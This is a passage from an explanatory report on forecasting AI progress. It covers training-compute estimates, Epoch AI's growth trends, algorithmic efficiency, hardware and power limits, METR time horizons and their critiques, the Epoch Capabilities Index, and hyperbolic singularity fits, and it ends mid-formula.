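Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. In large training runs it is typically 30–50%, because chips spend time waiting for data. For ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, OpenAI reported roughly 2,500 days of work on Nvidia's V100 chip, which has a peak speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At 30% utilisation and 86,400 seconds a day, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

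OpenAI gave neither the utilisation nor the number format, so Epoch AI assumed both. At 50% utilisation, the result would be 1.35 × 10²². For another model trained on a V100, Epoch AI estimates that its answer could be off by a factor of four because the format is unknown. The same error here would reduce the lower figure to 2.0 × 10²¹. The result could therefore vary nearly sevenfold, even though the chip and the training time are known.

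Because the inputs are multiplied together, their errors multiply too. If three inputs may each be wrong by a factor of two, the result may be wrong by as much as a factor of eight. Independent errors partly cancel, so a typical combined error would be a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3.

### Epoch AI's database

Most recent trend estimates rely on Epoch AI's *AI Models* database, which holds more than 3,700 models going back to 1950. Epoch AI aims to include models that set a record on a recognised test, have over 1,000 citations or a million monthly users, or have similar historical importance. An automated search looks for new releases every week, and staff add others by hand. Because the database consists of models that people noticed, it is not a complete list or a random sample of all models.

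Each entry has a confidence label that stands for a 90% interval. The last column below converts the interval into time, assuming training compute grows fivefold a year.

| Label | Error, either way | Equivalent in time |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | factor of 3 | 8 months |
| Likely | factor of 10 | 17 months |
| Speculative | factor of 31 | 26 months |

As with computer prices, errors of this size matter much less for a long trend than for a single model.

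Developers are publishing less of the information these estimates rely on. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they publish, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

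When the usual inputs for estimating a model's training compute are missing, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate the compute that would produce the model's score. The final estimate is the median across all benchmarks. Epoch AI tested the method by hiding known compute values, and on average the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-v2, the estimate was 4.6 times too high.

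Compute estimates inferred from benchmark scores can't be used to show that more compute produces better scores, because the argument would be circular, and Epoch AI advises leaving them out of such studies. The method also overestimates the compute used to train newer models, which need less of it to reach the same score, and it does not work for reasoning models, which do extra computing while they answer. Sometimes the only evidence available is a passing remark. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI used this to estimate a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

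### How 3.4 months became 5.2

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition program, and AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* records that OpenAI selected about 15 fairly well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate how much.

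With so few points, the last one strongly affects the estimated doubling time. A 300,000-fold rise is about 18 doublings. Had AlphaGo Zero used a tenth as much compute, there would have been 15 over the same period, and the doubling time between the two endpoints would have been 4.2 months. AlphaGo Zero was also an odd system to end on, since most of its compute went into simulating games to learn from. Within two months, Carey (2018) pointed out in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing at this rate would quickly become unaffordable.

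In 2022 researchers at Epoch AI fitted a much larger sample and found that training compute had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, doubling every six months. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* uses three times as many estimates, with data up to May 2024, and shows how much the growth rate depends on which models are included. In the table, "top 10" means models that were among the ten largest when they came out.

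| Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's selection | 2012–2017 | 11.5-fold | 3.4 months |
| All notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1-fold | 5.9 months |
| Top 10 | 2010–2024 | 5.3-fold | 5.0 months |
| Top 10, without two AlphaGo systems | after 2018 | 4.2-fold | 5.8 months |
| Top 10, with them | after 2018 | 3.3-fold | 7.0 months |
| Notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5-fold | 3.7 months |
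| Top 10 language models | after mid-2020 | 5.0-fold | 5.2 months |

The AlphaGo systems were so large for their time that including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. Language models show a high growth rate because they started small and caught up with the rest of the field around 2020. After that, they could grow only as fast as the largest training runs.

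Growth among the largest models slowed around 2018, however Epoch AI treated the outliers. The group suggests, though it is not confident, that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the computers available, so researchers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters. OpenAI's rate may therefore have described a brief catch-up fairly well, but it was a poor forecast. Extending that rate from GPT-3 in May 2020 gives 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest model of March 2023, about 13 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Fourfold growth a year gives about half the estimate, and fivefold growth gives about one and a half times the estimate.

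That comparison makes the later figures look better than they should, because Epoch AI had already seen GPT-4 when it chose them. Using only data from before GPT-3, it would have found a growth rate between threefold and sevenfold a year, depending on the sample. The forecast for March 2023 would have ranged from 6.5 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 lies inside that range, but the top of the range is more than ten times the bottom after less than three years.

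Epoch AI also tested for hyperbolic growth. For all notable models, a hyperbola fitted almost as well as an exponential and did better in 24% of the random resamplings of the data. For the ten largest models, the hyperbola never did better, and an exponential that slowed down fitted best. Growth was much slower before 2010, so the group does not rule out acceleration over a longer period, but the recent data on frontier models do not support a curve that reaches infinity.

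### Has growth slowed again?

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold a year, or doubling times of 6.0 to 4.6 months.

Training compute has grown more slowly for the best models than for the largest ones. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. At fivefold growth a year, they would have used 56 times as much. Developers had found a way to improve models with less compute. Until late 2024, they typically used 100 times more compute on pre-training, in which a model learns from a mass of text, than on post-training, which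 refines it. New techniques for teaching models to reason then let developers cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training match the performance that had taken $200 million of pre-training.

Epoch AI expected this to be a pause, because post-training would soon take up a large share of the budget and could then grow no faster than the whole. There is too little public data to tell whether it was. In September 2026 the largest run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, released by xAI in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On the fivefold annual trend, the largest run by December 2026 should be ten times the size of Grok 4's. One outside guess, in the LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, is 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a leading 2026 model, only 2.6 times Grok 4's figure. Either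 growth has slowed or the largest runs are now secret, and a trend fitted to disclosed runs can't show which.

It is also becoming harder to decide which computation to include in the total. Estimates usually count the final training run but not the experiments that led up to it. If a large model generates the training text for a smaller one, estimates normally exclude the large model's compute too.

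### Getting more from each operation

Algorithmic efficiency rises as the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls. The simplest way to track it is to find the model that reaches that level with the least compute each year. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image recognition and found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months. The pace varied by task. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* reports that a Transformer matched an older translation system with 61 times less compute three years later, a doubling every six months.

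Few language models score exactly the same, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used a statistical model instead. They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of how well a model predicts text, and fitted a formula in which performance depends on the model's size, the amount of training data and the date. A simplified version with data alone looks like this:

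performance = a + b × ln(data) + c × year

The ratio c/b converts a year of better methods into the equivalent growth in data. If waiting a year helps as much as tripling the data, methods are improving threefold a year. With their full formula, Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Updating their data widened the interval to between 2 and about 20 months.

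The formula wrongly treats all models from the same date as equally well designed. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that if the quality of a developer's methods is related to the size of its datasets, the fitted b will be wrong. Experiments that avoid this problem by holding the methods fixed suggest that the fitted b is far too low. As a first pass, Whitfill estimates that progress was overstated by a factor of about nine, which would lengthen the doubling time from 8 months to six years.

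Other researchers get much faster rates.

| Source | Gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Ho and colleagues, text prediction | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, many tests | 6-fold (2 to 50) | 4.6 months |
| Epoch AI's best guess, 2026 | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 3.6 months |
| MIRI, many tests | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 3 months |

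*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts scores from many tests on one scale. Its direct comparisons of pairs of models gave efficiency gains of between twofold and 400-fold a year. The highest single estimate is from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of AI. It draws a line through the most efficient models at each level of ability. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which were easy to beat with less compute because their developers had used a great deal of it to make up for inefficient methods. That objection seems right if the aim is to measure progress in the best methods, though the higher figure may still describe how fast competitors can catch up with a leader that uses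 compute inefficiently.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three similar doubling times: 8 months from the text-prediction figure by Ho and colleagues, 6 months from a guess by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 7½ months from the falling price of using open models. These estimates measure such different things that their agreement is weak evidence for any of them.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review from February 2026, gives a best guess that training efficiency grows tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold. It warns that this guess might change from day to day. It also describes this figure as hard to believe, because it implies a millionfold gain in efficiency between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart but have fairly similar designs.

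### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the improvements behind the gains in efficiency. They removed one improvement at a time from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate gains implied that a modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM (the leading design for language before 2017), but the measured figure was 7.9.

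By contrast, the fits by Ho and colleagues imply a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the gap by showing that the Transformer's advantage grows with the amount of training. In their small experiments, it rose from 7.9-fold at a low level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating this trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from switching from LSTMs to early Transformers. A better split of compute between model size and training data multiplies that gain by 3.7, and everything else they included multiplies it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold.

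Progress measured this way can continue even when nobody invents anything. If developers keep the same modern Transformer design and only train it with more compute each year, its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by 63% a year, though it does not rise at all relative to an ordinary Transformer. The 63% figure rests on Gundlach and colleagues' assumption that compute grows 4.1-fold a year, so each tenfold increase in compute raises the advantage over the LSTM about 2.2-fold.

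Developers with small budgets have seen much smaller gains. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, efficiency may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates that efficiency at 10¹⁸ FLOP doubled about every 13 months, with almost all of the improvement due to the Transformer.

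The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and less than 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, so the result for 2023 is an extrapolation across about five powers of ten. Nobody has spent years tuning LSTMs at large scale, and better tuning might shrink the gap. Epoch AI attributes part of the measured progress to scale and another part to better training data. Developers now filter text heavily and train small models on the output of larger ones. DistilBERT, an early model trained this way, kept 97% of a larger model's ability with 3% of the compute. Data and post-training better explain the past few years, when models kept improving although the compute used for the best ones grew slowly.

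### Effective compute

Forecasters often combine the two trends into one quantity:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

Effective compute is the amount of compute that a developer would have needed to get the same performance with the methods of some earlier year. Growth factors multiply, so if compute grows fivefold in a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. If compute doubles every 5.2 months and efficiency every 8 months, effective compute doubles every 3.2 months.

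In Epoch AI's central estimates, training compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 10-fold, so effective compute grows 50-fold. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the 80% interval for effective compute runs from about 10-fold to 250-fold a year, or from 10⁵-fold to 10¹²-fold over five years. Nearly all of that width comes from the uncertainty in efficiency, so more accurate counts of training compute would hardly narrow it.

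The errors are unlikely to be independent, however. When a forecaster overestimates a model's compute, the model also looks less efficient, so the product of compute and efficiency changes little. But if more compute causes part of the efficiency gain, slower growth in compute also slows that gain, and a forecast that extends the two trends separately will miss the combined slowdown.

### Money, chips and power

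Higher spending accounts for most of the growth in training compute. *Trends in AI* estimates that the cost of a training run rises 3.5-fold a year and that a dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance each year. Together, these imply that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year. Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train. If costs keep rising at the same rate, the largest training run would cost about $6 billion in mid-2027, $75 billion in mid-2029 and over $1 trillion in the second half of 2031.

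The next step or two look affordable. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending is growing fourfold a year. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that worldwide AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, so one training run in 2031 would cost as much as the whole industry's current annual capital spending.

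The supply of AI computing power is growing more slowly than the amount used in the largest training runs. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rises 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Fivefold annual growth in the largest run therefore doubles its share of the supply every year. Stanford HAI counts the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips worldwide. Since an H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, Grok 4's training took roughly 0.3% of what these chips could do in a year at 30% utilisation. If its share keeps doubling annually, the largest run would need a tenth of the world's capacity after about five years.

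The size of single data centres may be a tighter limit. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At 30% utilisation, a 100-day training run on the whole site would use about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, close to what the fivefold trend requires for the end of 2026. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, enough for about 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, but the trend requires nearly three times as much by then. To keep up with the trend, developers would have to link several sites or train for most of a year. Very large data centres take about two years to build, which leaves little time to add one that isn't already planned.

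Longer training runs have contributed to the growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that training compute grows 4.8-fold a year, but would grow only 3.2-fold if every run lasted exactly one year. Runs have been getting about 1.5 times longer each year. At that rate, run length would grow from 100 days to a full year in only about three years, and chips would age during these longer runs.

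Training runs that use more chips also need more electricity. An Anthropic and Amazon data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, holds the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. Ten times as much of the same equipment would need 11 gigawatts, more than a third of the 29.6 gigawatts that Stanford HAI gives for all AI data centres. More efficient chips will reduce that figure, but someone would still have to build the power supply before the training run could start.

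If training compute grew only as fast as the chip supply, at 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, efficiency gains that depend on scale would also shrink. Based on the relation Gundlach and colleagues measured, the yearly efficiency gain over the LSTM would fall from about 75% to 37%. Effective compute, measured against the LSTM, would then grow 3.4-fold a year instead of 8.7-fold, and its doubling time would lengthen from under four months to nearly seven.

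## Tests of what AI systems can do

Tests measure what a model can do, rather than how much compute went into training it. Once the leading models get nearly everything right, though, a test can no longer separate a good model from a much better one. Researchers call this saturation, and Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, observe that new benchmarks reach it more and more quickly. Measuring a trend over more than a few years therefore requires a scale that can compare results from different tests. Forecasters mostly use two such scales, the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

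### How METR measures a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, rates the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This length is the person's working time, not the model's, which is usually several times shorter.

For the first study, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six of the tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person between one and 30 seconds. Another 97 take between a minute and about 30 hours. Examples include finding a fact on Wikipedia (1 minute), repairing the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) and writing a program that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes). The remaining seven are research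 problems in machine learning, rated at eight hours each. A computer marks all the answers, so METR can use only tasks that can be checked automatically.

METR timed professionals on the longer tasks and its own staff on the shortest ones. The professionals had about five years' experience on average and earned bonuses for success and speed. Together, the two groups made more than 800 timed attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person took an hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long. METR had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

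Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and METR fitted a curve to its passes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, whatever β is. The fit picks the h and β that make the observed results most likely, and it gives less weight to each task in a group of similar ones. With a horizon of one hour and β = 1, the curve has these values:

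| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% |
| 16 hours | 6% |

This is very close to the curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the first study, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. These averages combine tasks with very different success rates. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take a person from 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

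Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date, for 13 models released from 2019 to early 2025, and fitted a straight line. The horizon had doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. They trust this slope more than any single horizon because the models share the same errors. If the tasks are too easy, for example, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the slope hardly changes.

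The line, when extended forward, reached a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. Even if all the horizons were overestimated tenfold, the line would reach that point only 3.3 doublings, or about two years, later.

METR's trend line is exponential, so it contains no singularity. METR also fitted a hyperbola to the same data, but the fit was much worse. A forecaster therefore has to decide how long a time horizon would have to be to matter, as the AI Futures Project does when it uses time horizons in its models of AI research.

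### Why the newest horizons are so uncertain

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a revised set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and changed 53, mostly because a description was confusing or the scoring had errors. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table shows horizons on the revised set, and its first four rows are the January estimates. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data file in October 2026. Those for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

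| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hours | 0.5–1.8 hours | 1.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours | 2.1 |
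| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 5.5 |

METR calculates the intervals by drawing many random samples from its tasks and results, with some repeated and others left out, and refitting the curve each time. The fit is reliable when a model succeeds at many tasks shorter than its horizon and fails at many longer ones. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and no task is longer than 30 hours. If a sample happens to contain few of the model's failures, the fitted horizon is far longer than the longest task, so the interval can reach 66 hours.

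There are so few long tasks that a handful can change the result. In a March review of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over seven, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning research problems on which it had done unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.

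Failures on the easiest tasks also lengthen a model's horizon, because they flatten the whole curve and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its results had improved. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 35%. The curve that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit used a single β for all models, whereas METR's standard method gives each model its own. METR had also just corrected an error in its fitting, and the correction shortened the horizons of recent models by up to a fifth.

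In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. In November it released a further revision of the task set, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new set includes tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones. Longer tasks postpone saturation, but it is harder to measure how long people take on them, since each timing of a 100-hour task takes someone two and a half working weeks.

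### Objections to the time horizon

Some critics doubt METR's figures for how long people take to complete the tasks. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its peers. METR replies that the people it timed were skilled professionals, but it acknowledges that it has few timings for the longest tasks, which matter most. Only five of the 31 longest tasks in the revised set had a measured human time. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four.

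Errors in the recorded task times inflate the horizons of the best models, because the tasks with the longest recorded times include many whose times are too high by chance. METR's rough correction would shorten these horizons by about 30%, though the plausible range runs from no change to 60%.

The trend is more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in human times included. Horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts lengthened them by 28–47%, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The analysis could not test whether stronger professionals took on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could change the slope.

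Kwa and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of tasks from real software projects with estimates of how long each takes a person. The horizon doubled about every 70 days on that benchmark, compared with every 104 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. They found that the time estimates were too low mainly for the easiest tasks, which made older models look weaker and growth look faster.

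Another objection is that the tasks are tidier than real work. They come with clear instructions, a computer can mark them, and they rarely involve other people or scarce resources. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as a novel situation or a need to coordinate in real time. The average was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. But on tasks under an hour, success rates rose by the same 40 percentage points on the messier half as on the tidier half. Messiness seems to lower the horizon without slowing its growth, at least over the narrow range METR could test.

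The November revision looked more closely at work that needs judgement. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best when a computer can check the answer, so progress on checkable tasks may not carry over to other tasks.

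Time horizons also depend on how well the people being timed know the work. On a few repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the models' results matched the contractors' times. Measured in maintainers' time, a one-hour horizon would be between 3 and 12 minutes. METR accepts this and compares its times to those of a new hire or a freelancer.

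Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside AI companies contradict the extrapolations. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Under METR's formula, these rates imply a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. Both are far below 12 hours, but the growth between them implies a doubling time of about five months, shorter than the roughly seven months of METR's long-run trend. The implied 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. The 80% figures are extrapolated well beyond the range of the data, but they agree with Naam's finding that reliable performance at OpenAI has improved much more slowly than the forecasts require.

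The choice of 50% is also contentious. Marcus calls it a low bar in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* and points out that many of METR's tasks remain unsolved if a model must succeed 80% or 95% of the time. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few faulty ones would spoil the result. It adds that in the first study the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days, the same pace as the 50% horizon.

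That reply has become less convincing. The 50% horizon was about four times as long as the 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but about ten times as long for Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours compared with a little over one hour. The wider gap may result from the curve METR fits to its data, since its alternative curves shorten the 50% horizon of recent models and can double the 80% horizon. Either way, a forecaster who wants to know when companies could hand over work without checking it should start from a horizon much shorter than the 50% one.

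### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI avoids human timings altogether. Its Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks by the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model gets a capability c, and each benchmark gets a difficulty d and a steepness a:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

A computer finds the set of values that best fits all the known scores. An old model and a new one can be compared even if they have no test in common, because other models have taken both the old tests and the new ones. When one benchmark saturates, a harder one replaces it.

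The table shows three made-up models on an easy test (difficulty 0) and a hard one (difficulty 4), both with a steepness of 1.

| Capability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |

Progress seems to slow sharply if we look only at the easy test, where a gain of 38 points is followed by one of 10, and to speed up sharply if we look only at the hard test. The index treats the two steps as equal, which is more sensible than relying on either test alone. It also combines the benchmarks into a single series, which limits the influence of any odd one.

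But the units are a convention. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged. So would a more drastic change. Call e^c a model's "strength" and e^d a test's "weight", and with a steepness of 1 the formula becomes

expected score = strength / (strength + weight)

This version fits any set of scores exactly as well as the original, but the three models now have strengths of 1, 7.4 and 54.6, which is exponential growth instead of equal steps. The same progress can therefore be a straight line on one scale and an exponential on the other. If the weight is the time a person needs for the task, this version is also METR's formula with β = 1.

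A forecaster could even create a singularity by rescaling the index. Suppose the index rises in a straight line and the forecaster replaces each score c with 1/(200 − c). For scores below 200, every model keeps its rank, but the line becomes a hyperbola that reaches infinity on the day the original score would have reached 200.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that a scale can show whether AI is improving exponentially or slowing down only if its units are equal, as degrees Celsius are. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. Lewis seems right that the shape of the line on an index of benchmark scores is weak evidence about the shape of progress. Such an index can still help forecast its own future values, or models' scores on the tests it combines.

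METR's scale uses a unit that people understand, but equal steps on it aren't equally difficult either. Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

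A high score on the index may also be a poor guide to how well a model does ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### Has progress sped up since 2024?

METR's doubling time depends heavily on the year the trend line starts. The last column of the table shows when each trend on the revised tasks would reach a horizon of one working month, starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026.

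| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | February 2028 |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | June 2027 |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | January 2027 |

The original tasks give 196 days here instead of 212 because the series had added models from later in 2025. METR had to keep the old estimates for models from before 2023.

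The choice of starting year moves the date by more than a year. The change of tasks also matters because it steepened the line, lowering the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising that of GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. People can easily leave out the starting year when they retell the result. Newsroom America describes the original chart as showing a doubling every four months, but the first study found a doubling every seven months. The revised tasks give about four months for the trend since 2023.

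Starting the trend in a later year leaves fewer models, so each one has more influence on the result. Kwa and colleagues had already found a doubling time of about three months using only models from 2024, and they warned that extrapolating from it would not be robust. A forecaster who fits a new line from the point where the chart seems to bend will also tend to exaggerate the bend, because chance alone produces bends somewhere in a noisy series.

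Fithian's result suggests one way the scale could have created the speed-up. The leading models crossed the easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes around 2024, when the trend became steeper. But growth stayed fast afterwards. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 fourteen months later, a doubling every 3.4 months. If the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was only 5.3 hours, the low end of its interval, the doubling time was 4.7 months, still shorter than seven months. Lee concludes that the further acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact, and the wide interval supports that narrower claim.

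Indexes that combine many benchmarks give mixed evidence on whether progress has sped up. Marcus cites a chart by Naam in which Claude Mythos Preview, whose result on METR's chart had alarmed people, was close to the existing trend on the Epoch index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR used a similar index, one that Anthropic uses, and found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Zvi grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the results for public models alone could be read as a single jump, and that the case for a lasting speed-up depends on including unreleased models.

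These comparisons are also limited because the index's units are not equal. A sudden change of pace would show up under any smooth rescaling of the index, but a gradual one could disappear under some rescalings. Only a few leading models come out each year, so it is hard to tell whether a change was sudden or gradual. Progress on software tasks whose results can be checked has probably been faster since 2024 than in the five years before, but the size and date of the change are not well established.

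The data also don't show an approaching limit. One analyst fitted an S-curve to METR's series in early 2026, but METR objects that growth has not slowed, so small changes in the data would enormously change the level at which the curve flattens.

### Exact dates from weak proxies

METR's series takes weeks of testing for every model and gives a date with a margin of years. In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, Pedersen uses data that are much easier to collect and gives a date to the millisecond. He complained that people in San Francisco argued about the singularity without ever offering a number, so he fitted a hyperbola to each of five measures of AI progress and arrived at Tuesday, 18 July 2034.

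*The Singularity Will Occur on a Tuesday*, a set of notes on the essay of the same name, lists the five measures: scores on MMLU (a benchmark of exam questions), tokens per dollar, the time between major model releases, the share of code written by GitHub's assistant Copilot, and the number of papers about "emergent" behaviour on a site where researchers post new work. Only the number of papers curved towards infinity, while the other four measures moved in roughly straight lines.

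The fit can be written as

y = k / (T − t) + c

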